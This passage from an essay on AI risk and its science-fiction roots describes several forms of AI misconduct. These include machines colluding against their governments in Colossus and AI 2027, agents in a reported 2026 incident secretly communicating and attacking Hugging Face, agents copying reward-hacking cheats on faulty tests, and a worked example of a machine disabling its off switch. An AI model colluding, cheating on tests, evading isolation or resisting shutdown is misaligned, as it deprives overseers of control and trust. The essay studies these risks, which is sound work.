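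Hanson was right that the claim had lost most of its content, but the strong version was never compatible with the rest of Vinge's argument. If nobody can know anything about a superhuman mind, nobody can know that it would escape confinement. Vinge needed a reason to be confident that it would escape, even if he couldn't say how.

### Knowing who will win

Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a chess match in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states more generally that, where perfect play is not possible, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to foresee its moves to build something that played better than they did, though they could still predict that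 it would usually win.

Vingean uncertainty is this combination of knowing less about the next move and more about the result. Arbital explains it with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the player facing it estimates the probability of every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to the player's estimates. The player therefore makes the same predictions about either opponent's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

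Suppose the player guesses well enough to give Deep Blue's actual choice a 50% chance every time. RandomBlue would still match forty of those choices in a row only about once in a trillion attempts, and in most games it would soon blunder. When Deep Blue makes a strange move, it has probably found something the player missed, but a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake. Someone with unlimited computing power could not hold both expectations, because they could calculate from the probabilities how each game would end, which real players can't do.

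A reader of Arbital objected that a person could, in principle, predict Deep Blue by working through its program on paper. That is true, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, without sleep, a person would need more than 1,100 years to work out a single three-minute move. The principle therefore concerns what someone can predict in the time available, and it applies to both weak and strong superhumanity. It fails in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where a careful child can follow even the best play.

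The chess example also depends on knowing the player's goal, which Deep Blue's programmers had chosen. If people don't know a machine's goal, they can predict only the steps that would help with almost any goal, such as gathering energy or, for Vinge's prisoner, getting out of the house. Arbital compares this to finding an alien machine and recognising that its cables carry power without knowing what the power is for.

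Vinge clearly supplied the name, largely because of Campbell's letter, but it is less clear that he originated the idea. Good had already written that machines would design the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", in a paper that appeared at about the same time as "Bookworm, Run!". The chess argument doesn't depend on either of them. Arbital also explicitly rejects the part of Vinge's view that made the best drama, the idea that people can know nothing about minds more intelligent than their own.

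### Approving a successor

The principle causes the most trouble when an agent has to decide whether to build a more intelligent one. It cannot approve each of the successor's future actions in advance, because it would have to be as intelligent as the successor to predict them, so it needs a general reason to trust the design. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky uses the title term for this kind of reasoning and gives Deep Blue's programmers as an example. They had studied how Deep Blue searched through possible moves, so they had good grounds to believe that it was trying to win.

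In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed attempts to make this mathematical, in a paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces. They argued that the usual model of a rational agent does not help. In that model, an agent scores each action a by adding up the value U of every possible outcome o, weighted by its probability:

expected utility of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

If the action is "build this successor", the outcomes depend on everything the successor will do. The usual model assumes that the agent can work all this out, but according to the principle, a real agent cannot.

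Fallenstein and Soares therefore turned to agents that act only on formal proofs. Such an agent tries to prove that any action its successor takes will be safe, rather than that the successor will take a particular action. One natural way to do this is to build a successor that also acts only on proofs. The first agent can then reason that the successor will take an action only after proving it safe, and that whatever the successor proves is true, so any action it takes will be safe.

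The middle step causes the difficulty. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent mathematical system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The agent can therefore justify trusting the proofs of a successor that uses a weaker system than its own, but not, by this method, those of a successor that uses the same system. If every generation had to use a weaker system than its parent, the systems would eventually become too weak to be useful. Researchers have found partial solutions. Fallenstein and Soares did not expect real agents to base everything they do on proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

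Developers of present-day AI systems know less about what their systems aim for than Deep Blue's programmers did. Those programmers wrote the search and knew which positions it was built to prefer. Developers who train a system have to infer its goals from tests, which show only some of its behaviour. An AI system that helps to design its successor also has to infer the successor's goals from tests, and people who rely on its judgement have to trust both systems.

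## Rival machine powers that fight, bargain or merge

Vinge's imaginary prisoner thinks a million times faster than its keepers. Another machine could keep up with it, so people might be safer with several superhuman machines than with one, provided that the machines didn't side with each other. Researchers use "multipolar outcome" to mean a future in which several AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates. In some stories about such a future, the machines go to war and people are caught between them. In others, the machines make a deal at humanity's expense, or one machine protects people from another.

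### The TechnoCore's factions

The outcome is war in Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990). People have spread to some two hundred worlds and depend on the AIs of the TechnoCore for the "farcaster" portals that connect most of them. Humanity's survival depends on a dispute among the Core's three factions, in which people have no say. According to Webb's *The Hyperion Cantos by Dan Simmons* (2019), the Volatiles want to remove people altogether, the Stables favour continued coexistence, and the Ultimates would make way for a negotiated new order. Shmoop's study guide *The TechnoCore* instead describes the Ultimates as indifferent to people and interested only in knowing everything.

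Even the Stables, the faction that favours coexistence, use people. They build a human body with the personality of the poet John Keats to trap part of a rival, human god. That part has fled back in time from a war with the machines' own god. Meanwhile the Core attacks the human worlds with a fleet disguised as that of the Ousters, a branch of humanity adapted to living in space. When the head of the human government learns that the Core lives inside the farcaster network, she orders the network's destruction. This stops the invasion but cuts the worlds off from one another, and she lets rioters kill her. Webb describes the Core as destroyed. In *The Rise of Endymion* (1997), set more than 270 years later, the Core has survived and is secretly working with the Catholic Church, which by then governs most of humanity.

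The novels hint at why such intelligent beings can't settle their differences. The Core can predict about 99% of human events for up to two hundred years, but it can't predict events on the planet Hyperion, so each faction can hope they will go its way. The factions also disagree about a project to build an Ultimate Intelligence far stronger than any of them. An agreement they made beforehand might not hold once that intelligence existed. People who study wars between states are familiar with both problems.

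### Why rational machines might still fight

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that intelligent opponents ever fight. The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known answer for human wars in 1995, arguing that rational states may fight because each has private information it can't credibly share, or because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) apply the puzzle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. All three wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent future technology from causing suffering on a very large scale. They call a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone in it.

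Suppose two machines have 100 units of something to divide, such as energy or computing power. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 10. For either side, then:

value of war = 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

Any split that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than war, and a side that gets exactly 40 does as well as it would by fighting. The range of possible bargains, from 40–60 to 60–40, is 20 units wide, which is exactly what the two sides together would lose by fighting.

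Now suppose one side overestimates its chances. If it thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, it expects 55 from a war, and the two can still agree on anything that gives it between 55 and 60. If it thinks it has a 75% chance, it expects 65. The other side, which still expects 40, will never offer more than 60, so they fight. More generally, if p₁ is the first side's estimate of its own chance of winning, p₂ is the second side's estimate of that same chance, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of war, no bargain is possible when:

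100 × (p₁ − p₂) > c₁ + c₂

If each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself, the estimates have to differ by more than 20 percentage points. If each would lose only 2, a difference of more than 4 points would be enough. Machines that could restore themselves from backups might lose little from fighting, which would leave them less room to bargain.

The two sides could try to resolve this by sharing what they know. Suppose the confident side is right, because it has a secret weapon that gives it a 75% chance of winning. If the other side knew this, it would expect only 15 from a war, and they could agree on any split that gave the stronger side between 65 and 85. But a side with no secret weapon would make the same claim, so the other side has little reason to believe it without proof, and proof might show the enemy how to defend itself.

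Two sides that know everything may still fight if they cannot bind themselves to keep promises. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and a war would leave each side 10 worse off. Their chances of winning are even today, but one side is growing so fast that next year it will have a 90% chance. It offers a 50–50 split now. Next year it could reopen the bargain, and its rival, who would then expect nothing from a war, would have to accept 20 or less. The rival expects 40 from a war today, so it attacks, although both would have been better off if the growing side could have bound itself to keep its word. Some things, such as whether humanity survives, are also hard to divide. The two sides could draw lots, which would be worth 50 to each, but the loser would have to honour the result.

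AI could make these problems worse. Its abilities are hard to measure and can grow quickly, and there are no past wars between AIs to estimate the odds from. Clifton and colleagues examine the claim that even very capable AIs might not avoid wars that are damaging by their own standards. They also consider wars that are terrible for people but do the AIs little harm. In the example, an AI that gave no weight to human deaths would leave them out of c₁ and c₂, and the range of bargains would shrink accordingly.

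The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that even AIs that faithfully try to do what their overseers intend could end up in a conflict the overseers would not endorse. An AI might misjudge how its overseers would want it to answer a threat, or have to answer before it could ask them. The introduction to the same series, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, lists several other research programmes motivated partly by the danger of large-scale AI conflict. This reasoning about conflict clearly comes from the study of human wars and does not depend on Simmons's fiction.

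### Two enemies that join

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer called Colossus irreversible control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it. The two machines begin by exchanging elementary arithmetic and soon move on to mathematics that nobody on either side can follow. Alarmed, the leaders cut the link. Each machine then fires a missile at the other's country, and the leaders give in. In the film, Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys an oil field in Siberia and a nearby town.

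The machines are threatening both governments to get the same thing, so this is joint extortion, although it looks like a nuclear exchange between enemies. They go on to merge, and they also order the death of Guardian's designer, whom they consider redundant. In the film, engineers secretly begin to replace the missiles' detonators with fakes, but Colossus has been watching and explodes two of the missiles as a lesson. It offers people a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied dead".

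Colossus prevents war, as its makers asked. The two machines agree easily because both were built for defence, they have nothing to compete over, and one machine in charge of all the missiles can keep the peace better than two. Their agreement takes away humanity's right to govern itself, a loss that neither machine was designed to consider.

In *The Second Superintelligence*, a talk about what would happen if two superintelligences appeared at about the same time, Tyler says he thinks the film's outcome is unlikely. He expects the two to have incompatible goals and to try to eclipse each other. But incompatible goals don't make war inevitable. In the bargaining example, every unit one side gains is a unit the other loses, and both still prefer a deal. Tyler also doubts that two would appear together, because he expects the first to spread too fast for a competitor to get started, helped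 by trade secrets and winner-takes-all markets. Several companies have so far stayed close behind one another, which is some evidence against his view, although none of them has built a superintelligence.

Machines may have ways of trusting each other that people lack. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, studied programs that can read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. One of their programs, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots do cooperate, though it might seem that each would be stuck waiting for the other.

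Löb's theorem, which makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor's proofs, solves the problem here. According to the theorem, a mathematical system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. Anyone can prove that much from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

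FairBot is a short program with fully readable code and, in the ideal case, unlimited time to look for proofs. Present-day AI systems are much harder to read and could prove very little about one another. A machine also has to be sure that its rival will run the code it has shown. Yudkowsky nevertheless expects sufficiently intelligent machines to overcome such obstacles and behave like a single agent, so that people could no longer play them off against each other. People couldn't easily join an agreement between machines, because they have no code to show.

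### The deal in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month scenario in which an American company and a Chinese one race to build superintelligence. In the worse of its two endings, both countries' AIs acquire goals their makers never intended. After a dangerous military build-up, the AIs negotiate a treaty to replace themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Although the governments believe Consensus-1 will serve their countries, it serves the two AIs, and in 2030 it wipes out humanity.

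In the better ending, the American AI is loyal to its overseers and the Chinese AI is not, but they still make a deal. The Chinese AI helps bring down its own government in return for a share of the resources in space. This ending is good for most people, but it should worry any government that expects its AI to negotiate on its behalf.

The common successor, Consensus-1, is a clever answer to the problem of broken promises. If a fast-growing AI merely promised to leave its rival half of everything, it could break that promise when it became strong enough. Once Consensus-1 has replaced both AIs, neither is left to break the agreement. The two AIs still have to check that Consensus-1 will divide things as they agreed. This is the same problem as approving any successor, except that an opponent helps design this one.

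In both *Colossus* and the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the machines of two rival superpowers reach an understanding that people can't follow and become one machine, which then rules. But Colossus and Guardian already have much the same goal, and they take power openly by threatening people. The AIs in *AI 2027* have different goals, so they have to compromise, and they take power by deceiving people into signing what looks like a peace treaty.

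There is good evidence that the authors reasoned their way to the deal. They describe extrapolating trends, running about 25 tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs, and collecting comments from more than a hundred readers. Kokotajlo had earlier worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk. In 2019 he wrote about a problem in bargaining theory, the danger that agents might rush to make binding threats before their rivals could. He could therefore have got the idea from his own work on bargaining rather than from films.

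The evidence that the deal came from fiction is weaker. Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, had published a short story in 2017 in which a newly created superintelligence makes a deal with a much older one. But that story drew on discussions of decision theory among people interested in AI safety, so it is as much a product of the theory as a source for the scenario. Players in a tabletop exercise may also draw on film plots they half remember. A draft or notes mentioning *Colossus* would change this assessment, but without them, *AI 2027* appears to have borrowed the form of a story and worked out the deal independently.

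### One machine as a guard against another

*Person of Interest* is more hopeful about having two machines. Harold Finch, a programmer, builds the Machine for the American government after the September 2001 attacks. It monitors everyone's communications to predict terrorist attacks. Finch fears its owners might misuse it, so he seals it off and limits its output to little more than a social security number. Samaritan, a rival system that a private intelligence firm has obtained, has no such restrictions. Its operators can aim it at anyone, and it will kill people it considers disruptive.

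In "The Cold War", an episode from December 2014, Samaritan tries to lure the Machine out of hiding by first taking over its work of preventing murders in New York and then letting crime surge. The two talk through human spokespeople, a hacker and a small boy. The Machine defends free will, Samaritan argues that people need firm guidance, and they part as enemies. Like a side with a secret weapon, the Machine would have trouble bargaining even if it wanted to, because anything that proved its strength might also help Samaritan find it.

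The Machine protects people for years but can't defeat Samaritan by itself. Finch eventually releases a virus that destroys Samaritan along with much of the world's computing infrastructure. The virus also shuts down the Machine, although a copy survives on a satellite. Like Vinge's Countermeasure, Finch's remedy does enormous damage. Viewers can tell the Machine from Samaritan because they know Finch, but the two would look much alike to a stranger, since both are secret programs that watch everybody.

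Anyone using such a guard in real life would have to stop it from joining the other side. Suppose two AIs watch each other, and each receives 5 units for loyal service. If they plot together, they split 100 units if they succeed and get nothing if they fail. Plotting is then worth more than loyalty if its chance of success is above 10%. If their owners pay 30 units to an AI that reports a plot, plotting is worth more than reporting only if its chance of success is above 60%. With ten AIs, each conspirator's share would be at most 10 units, so each would do better to report the others.

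Drexler has made a similar argument for using many AIs that differ in design and task and can rarely communicate, because a conspiracy among them would be fragile. Hendrycks's AI Leviathan also depends on there being many AIs. The arithmetic assumes that people can still give the reward after an AI reports a plot, and that the AI believes they will. It fails if the AIs are so much stronger than people that a plot by any two of them is sure to succeed, or if all ten are copies of one system and count a gain for one as a gain for all.

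The Culture is the civilisation in a series of novels that the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. Many superintelligences, called Minds, run its ships and artificial worlds. They do nearly all the work and make most of the important decisions, while people live more or less as they please, without money or want. Nobody could stop the Minds if they turned on humanity, but they like people and so look after them.

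The Minds don't always agree, and some of them deceive the rest. In *Excession* (1996), a group of them secretly manoeuvres the Affront, a species notorious for its cruelty, into starting a war, to give the Culture an excuse to reform it by force. Other Minds uncover the plot, and the war ends almost as soon as it begins. The conspiracy fails for roughly the reason Drexler gives, which is that there are many independent Minds and most of them want no part in it. But these Minds also share a basic decency, and their numbers would not be reassuring without it.

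Banks says little about why the Culture's Minds are decent. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture has found that an AI built without any of its makers' character abandons the physical universe at once, so it gives its Minds some of its own outlook. AI safety researchers would like to do something similar, but Banks doesn't suggest how. The Culture is useful mainly as a reminder that a multipolar outcome could go very well for people who have no power, as long as most of the powerful wish them well.

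### What groups of agents did in 2026

In 2026, real AI agents cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a very difficult cybersecurity test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a hierarchy with its own management rules, in which one agent assigned jobs to the others. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join.

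Nobody had told these agents to organise, so the case makes unauthorised cooperation among AIs much harder to dismiss as a film plot. It is weaker evidence about how rival AIs would behave, because the agents worked for one company, faced the same test and had little to bargain over. They were more like Colossus and Guardian, which already had the same goal, than like the American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027*.

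Bad behaviour can also spread without any agreement. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In most of them, agents were given a programming problem with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did after seeing that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

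The agents in these experiments seem to have taken an accepted cheat partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of what worked. This is a problem for anyone who relies on AIs to guard one another, because a guard that reads a lot of bad work may start to copy it. The agents weren't conspiring, and Drexler's argument about conspiracies doesn't cover this case, because an agent that picks up a habit from its neighbours hasn't weighed a reward for reporting them.

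But Vaid also found that warnings from honest agents could reduce cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat when nobody objected. The number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, though, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat carried no label.

The models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. This somewhat supports the idea of using one kind of AI to guard another, although Vaid notes that in a different study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival OpenAI model. An AI that guards reliably in one setting may therefore guard poorly in another, so its owners would have to test it among the agents it was meant to watch.

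## What AI safety researchers took from the stories

Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to establish AI safety as a field, was 16 when he borrowed a book of Vinge's stories, *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), from the library. On page 47, Vinge predicted that the creation of intelligences greater than our own would bring history to "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky (1998) recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he first thought Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

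Yudkowsky's account of reading Vinge is better evidence than most memories of teenage reading, because he wrote it down on a public email list only two or three years later, when he was still 18. He also recalled that before then he had wanted to copy his mind into a computer, walk through his favourite fictional worlds, build his own planet and explore the galaxy without dying. A few months after reading Vinge, he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity", though he later said he had got large chunks of it wrong.

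The sentence that struck Yudkowsky, however, comes from Vinge writing as himself, not from a story. *True Names...And Other Dangers*, a review by Leggiere (1998), quotes the lines leading up to it, in which Vinge describes trying "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and finding himself "precipitated over an abyss". They are part of his account of the sequel that Campbell told him nobody could write. Yudkowsky was therefore persuaded by a novelist's short argument about the limits of novels. He might never have seen it at 16 if it hadn't been in a book of science fiction, so the stories helped bring it to his attention but did much less to convince him.

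Two non-fiction books had already changed Yudkowsky's life before he read Vinge's collection, according to a message he wrote in December 1998 (Yudkowsky 1998). One was *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's account of people who hope to defeat death and leave the planet. The other, which he read at about 14, was *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds, mathematics and AI. Yudkowsky joked that people had to read the three books in the right order. The first would make them enthusiastic, the second would supply some knowledge, and Vinge would then turn them into "a FANATIC". He was teasing Damien Sullivan, who had read all three in a different order, years apart, and had not become a radical believer in the Singularity. Sullivan is only one reader, but studies of career choice usually miss people like him, who read the same books and were not converted.

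### Enthusiasm before concern

Reading Vinge made Yudkowsky want to build AI as soon as possible, rather than worry about it. In a September 1998 message, he wrote that he had been sure that "the Powers will be ethical", and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. He had since begun to doubt the second part. He thought even ethical superhuman minds might take people apart for their atoms because it was efficient. He still wanted to go ahead. Every earlier generation had died, he reasoned, and humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years. Some generation would have to face the choice between Singularity and extinction, so he saw no reason to put it off.

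He added that his dedication would hardly change if the probabilities of the various dark outcomes were anywhere between 0% and 90%. Vinge's book had therefore given him a vocation that did not depend on any estimate of the danger. Only later did he come to hold the beliefs that now define AI safety, that a superhuman mind need not be ethical and that people should learn how to make it safe before they build it. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby's index to his posts about the period, places the change between about 2000 and 2003. If so, his conversion was complete roughly seven years after he read page 47.

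Yudkowsky was hopeful about AI in the period when he was closest to science fiction, and his fear followed years of argument about how an artificial mind would work. Even *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, Konstantinou's essay subtitled "AI doomerism as fan fiction", describes the young Yudkowsky as "on the side of the machines". This sequence doesn't fit the simplest version of a criticism sometimes made, that people got their fear of AI from novels. Fiction could still have influenced his later views, but his own account describes no comparable influence at that stage.

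A reader on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, once urged Muehlhauser to give Vinge more credit as a thinker about AI risk. The reader suggested that Yudkowsky might have come up with "Friendly AI", his early name for AI designed to be safe and beneficial, several years sooner if he had first encountered the Singularity in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which features a hostile superintelligence called the Blight.

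Yudkowsky was already using "Powers", the word for superhuman minds in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in 1998. He had probably read the novel by then, or at least picked up its vocabulary from people who had, and he still expected the Powers to be ethical. The novel doesn't force the opposite conclusion. Most of its Powers are harmless and soon lose interest in lesser beings, and the characters regard the Blight as a perversion of what a Power should be. The order in which he read the books may have mattered, as he joked, but there is no way to test this.

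### Other people's books

Max Harms, an AI researcher and novelist, grew up reading Frank Herbert's *Dune* and became, in his words, a transhumanist who "spends all day thinking about superintelligence". (Transhumanists want technology to take people beyond their biological limits.) *Dune* is a surprising influence, because its civilisation long ago destroyed its thinking machines and banned new ones. Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that Herbert named that crusade, the Butlerian Jihad, after Samuel Butler, who ended an 1863 letter to a newspaper by calling for war to the death against machines. If so, Butler's letter, which was a joke or close to one, indirectly influenced Harms through Herbert's novel.

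Harms's own novel *Crystal Society* has had a more direct effect. Several people in AI safety have told him that it alerted them to the risks. One reader, replying to his essay, called the series a major reason for their concern and was unusually specific about why. The reader had learned from it the difference between a mind that has more of what people have and a mind that is better in kind, which is close to Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. That led the reader to Bostrom's non-fiction.

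Many more people seem to have arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a long fan fiction that Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015, in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. Harms lists Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász, whose paper on programs that read each other's code introduced FairBot, as researchers for whom it was reportedly central. Another reader of the essay remembered a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, where some attendees were looking for questions that would split the group in half. The first that did was "Are you here because of HPMOR?"

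Not everyone at the reasoning reunion was an AI safety researcher, and some who said yes would probably have come anyway. Their answers are still some of the best evidence that fiction brought people towards the field, although the story was about wizards rather than machines at war. Most of those who said yes presumably went on to read Yudkowsky's essays and learned about AI there. Harms doubts that the story did more for the movement than the essays, and he came to the field by stumbling on Yudkowsky's technical work.

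Others credit no story. Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI for several years, has traced his concern to reading I. J. Good's paragraph about the intelligence explosion. Bostrom has said he was transformed as a teenager by an anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy that he found in a library. Plenty of people also read Vinge without ending up in AI safety. Max More, one of the founders of modern transhumanism, wrote an obituary, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, in which he says he read *True Names* in 1987 and *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which he greatly admired, in February 1993. He is troubled there that Vinge died without arranging to have his body frozen for later revival, but he doesn't discuss the Blight as a warning.

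Banks is the favourite among people who run AI companies. According to Nautilus, Jeff Bezos of Amazon cites the Culture novels, and Elon Musk has named SpaceX's landing platforms after spaceships in them. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, has called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Big Think points out that Banks's utopia has no place for billionaires. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has recommended the series as a picture of life after AGI. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, discusses Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988) in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the novel, a visitor from the Culture beats a brutal empire at the game its whole society is organised around. Amodei uses this to illustrate his hope that fairness and cooperation tend to win in the long run.

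These statements describe what the founders want, which is little evidence of what they expect. Musk was warning about AI well before he helped to start OpenAI, even though his favourite fictional superintelligences look after people. It is also easy to profess affection for the Culture, and people who build AI may be flattered to be seen as working towards it. Stronger evidence of the books' influence would be a decision that somebody made differently because of them, on something more important than the name of a landing platform.

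Testimony may also be biased in the other direction, understating how much the stories mattered. The reader who wanted more credit for Vinge also asked Muehlhauser to describe him as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, because people so often dismiss AI risk as "straight out of science fiction". Someone else, commenting on Harms's essay, thought that people hide the influence of fiction because they want others to believe that they form their views by reading serious papers. AI safety researchers have more reason than most to do this. The bias is probably weaker on LessWrong, where having read Vinge doesn't hurt anyone's reputation.

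### Twenty interviews

People who volunteer their memories on a forum tend to be the ones with a good story to tell. For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard instead interviewed 20 practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading, and combined the answers with published evidence. McCarty (2022) remarks in *AI & SF?* that scholars had discussed the connection between AI and science fiction for decades but had hardly studied it empirically.

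The two found that literature plays a role in six areas, though most of the examples are more modest than the areas sound. Under research focus, a man who works on network technology said that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) made his team think about a cooler interface, but did not give them their ideas. A researcher who works on computers and emotion had learned about human behaviour from Agatha Christie. On ethics, people mentioned Andrei Tarkovsky's films and *Madame Bovary*. When discussing the societies that AI might lead to, they cited the Culture novels, Kim Stanley Robinson's books about settling Mars, and the Bloomsbury group of writers and artists as a model of life without jobs. Many also discussed films such as *The Terminator*, partly because the public knows them and researchers have to explain how little they resemble the research.

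Dillon also counted how often each work came up. Those that dominated seem to have been mostly by white British and American men. This worried her because a shared set of books can keep people out of a field as well as draw them in.

The study is limited as evidence about AI safety researchers because it covered AI researchers in general, some of whom, such as interface designers, may never have had to think about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. It was also a pilot with only 20 participants. One of them named Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for choosing cognitive robotics. If no one else reported such an influence, the true share among British AI researchers could have been anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%, even if the 20 had been a random sample. People who agree to an interview about their reading will also look for ways it mattered. Dillon asks for further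 testing, with more people and in other fields.

Documents from the time avoid some of these problems. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) uses the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to study how literature influenced him. People in AI safety argued in public from the start, so the equivalent source for their field is the email lists of the 1990s, where Yudkowsky's two messages appeared. A historian could search the rest of the lists to see which books people mentioned before they began to worry about AI, and which only afterwards.

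### Godshatter and other borrowed words

The clearest trace of *A Fire Upon the Deep* in writing about AI safety is the word "godshatter". In the novel, it means the knowledge that a dying Power forces into Pham Nuwen so that he can operate the Countermeasure. Yudkowsky used the word differently in his November 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, which is about why people want so many different things.

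Natural selection favours only inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes a creature passes on, including the copies its relatives carry. An engineer with that aim might have built people who understood it and wanted nothing else. They would eat because they knew food helps them reproduce, and they would have no use for contraception. But brains that learn from rewards existed long before brains that could plan far ahead, so evolution had attached rewards to things that usually accompanied reproduction, such as sugar, sex and friendship. When creatures began to plan, they planned how to get those things, and the single goal became what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

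Applied to human evolution, the word "godshatter" keeps Vinge's image of something vast that leaves pieces of itself in a human being, but almost everything else about it changes. Vinge's Power is enormously intelligent and acts on purpose, whereas evolution has no mind. The Power gives Pham knowledge rather than the desires that evolution gave people. Pham uses what he was given to carry out the Power's plan, but people who use contraception are defeating the only thing evolution ever selected for.

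The essay matters to AI safety because training resembles evolution in this respect. Developers select for a high score, and a system may come to pursue whatever usually went along with high scores. Later LessWrong posts that link to the essay include one about what the success of language models implies for alignment and another about *AI 2027*, and a comment linked to it as recently as January 2026. The essay never mentions Vinge, and its argument comes from evolutionary biology. If Yudkowsky had written "a bundle of drives" instead, the argument and the objections to it would be the same. One LessWrong reader replied to such arguments that the failure to find a simple formula for what people want is only weak evidence that none exists, because people have tried very few of the enormous number of simple formulas.

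Vinge's term "Powers" has largely given way to "superintelligences", and other borrowings have less to do with him. Since late 2022 people in AI have drawn language models as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), holding up a mask with a smiley face. The monster stands for the raw model, and the mask for the training that makes it polite. The choice is apt because Lovecraft's shoggoths were artificial servants who rebelled against their makers, though most people who share the picture probably care more about how the monster looks. In a 2014 essay, Scott Alexander used the name Moloch, after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, for the kind of competition that leaves everyone worse off.

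The word "berserker" hardly caught on among AI safety researchers. People use it mostly when discussing Fermi's paradox, as Sandberg and Armstrong did while working at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, so those working on AI risk could have adopted it but had little use for it. Saberhagen's machines kill because their makers built them to kill, whereas the standard example in AI safety is a machine that makes paperclips and destroys people as a side effect, because they are in the way or consist of useful atoms. Calling that machine a berserker would suggest the wrong remedy, since a ban on building weapons would not prevent anyone from building it.

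### The words the field depends on

AI safety researchers' everyday terms come from ordinary English, geometry and philosophy rather than science fiction. "Alignment" ordinarily means pointing things in the same direction. The term became common in the field after 2014, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell was writing about the "value alignment" of machines, and it gradually displaced "Friendly AI". Bostrom took "orthogonality" from geometry, where two axes at right angles can vary independently, as he thinks intelligence and final goals can. "Instrumental convergence" is his name for the idea that agents with very different final goals will often want the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Philosophers had long called a thing instrumentally valuable if it is good only for what it leads to.

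"Corrigibility" means being open to correction. Nate Soares and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky, gave it a technical meaning in a 2015 paper about machines that let people switch them off or change them. Such machines are difficult to design. Suppose a machine picks the action with the highest expected score, and it scores 10 for finishing its job and 0 for being switched off. There is a 20% chance that people will press the off switch, and disabling the switch would lower the score by 1. The expected score is 8 if the machine leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it, so it will disable the switch.

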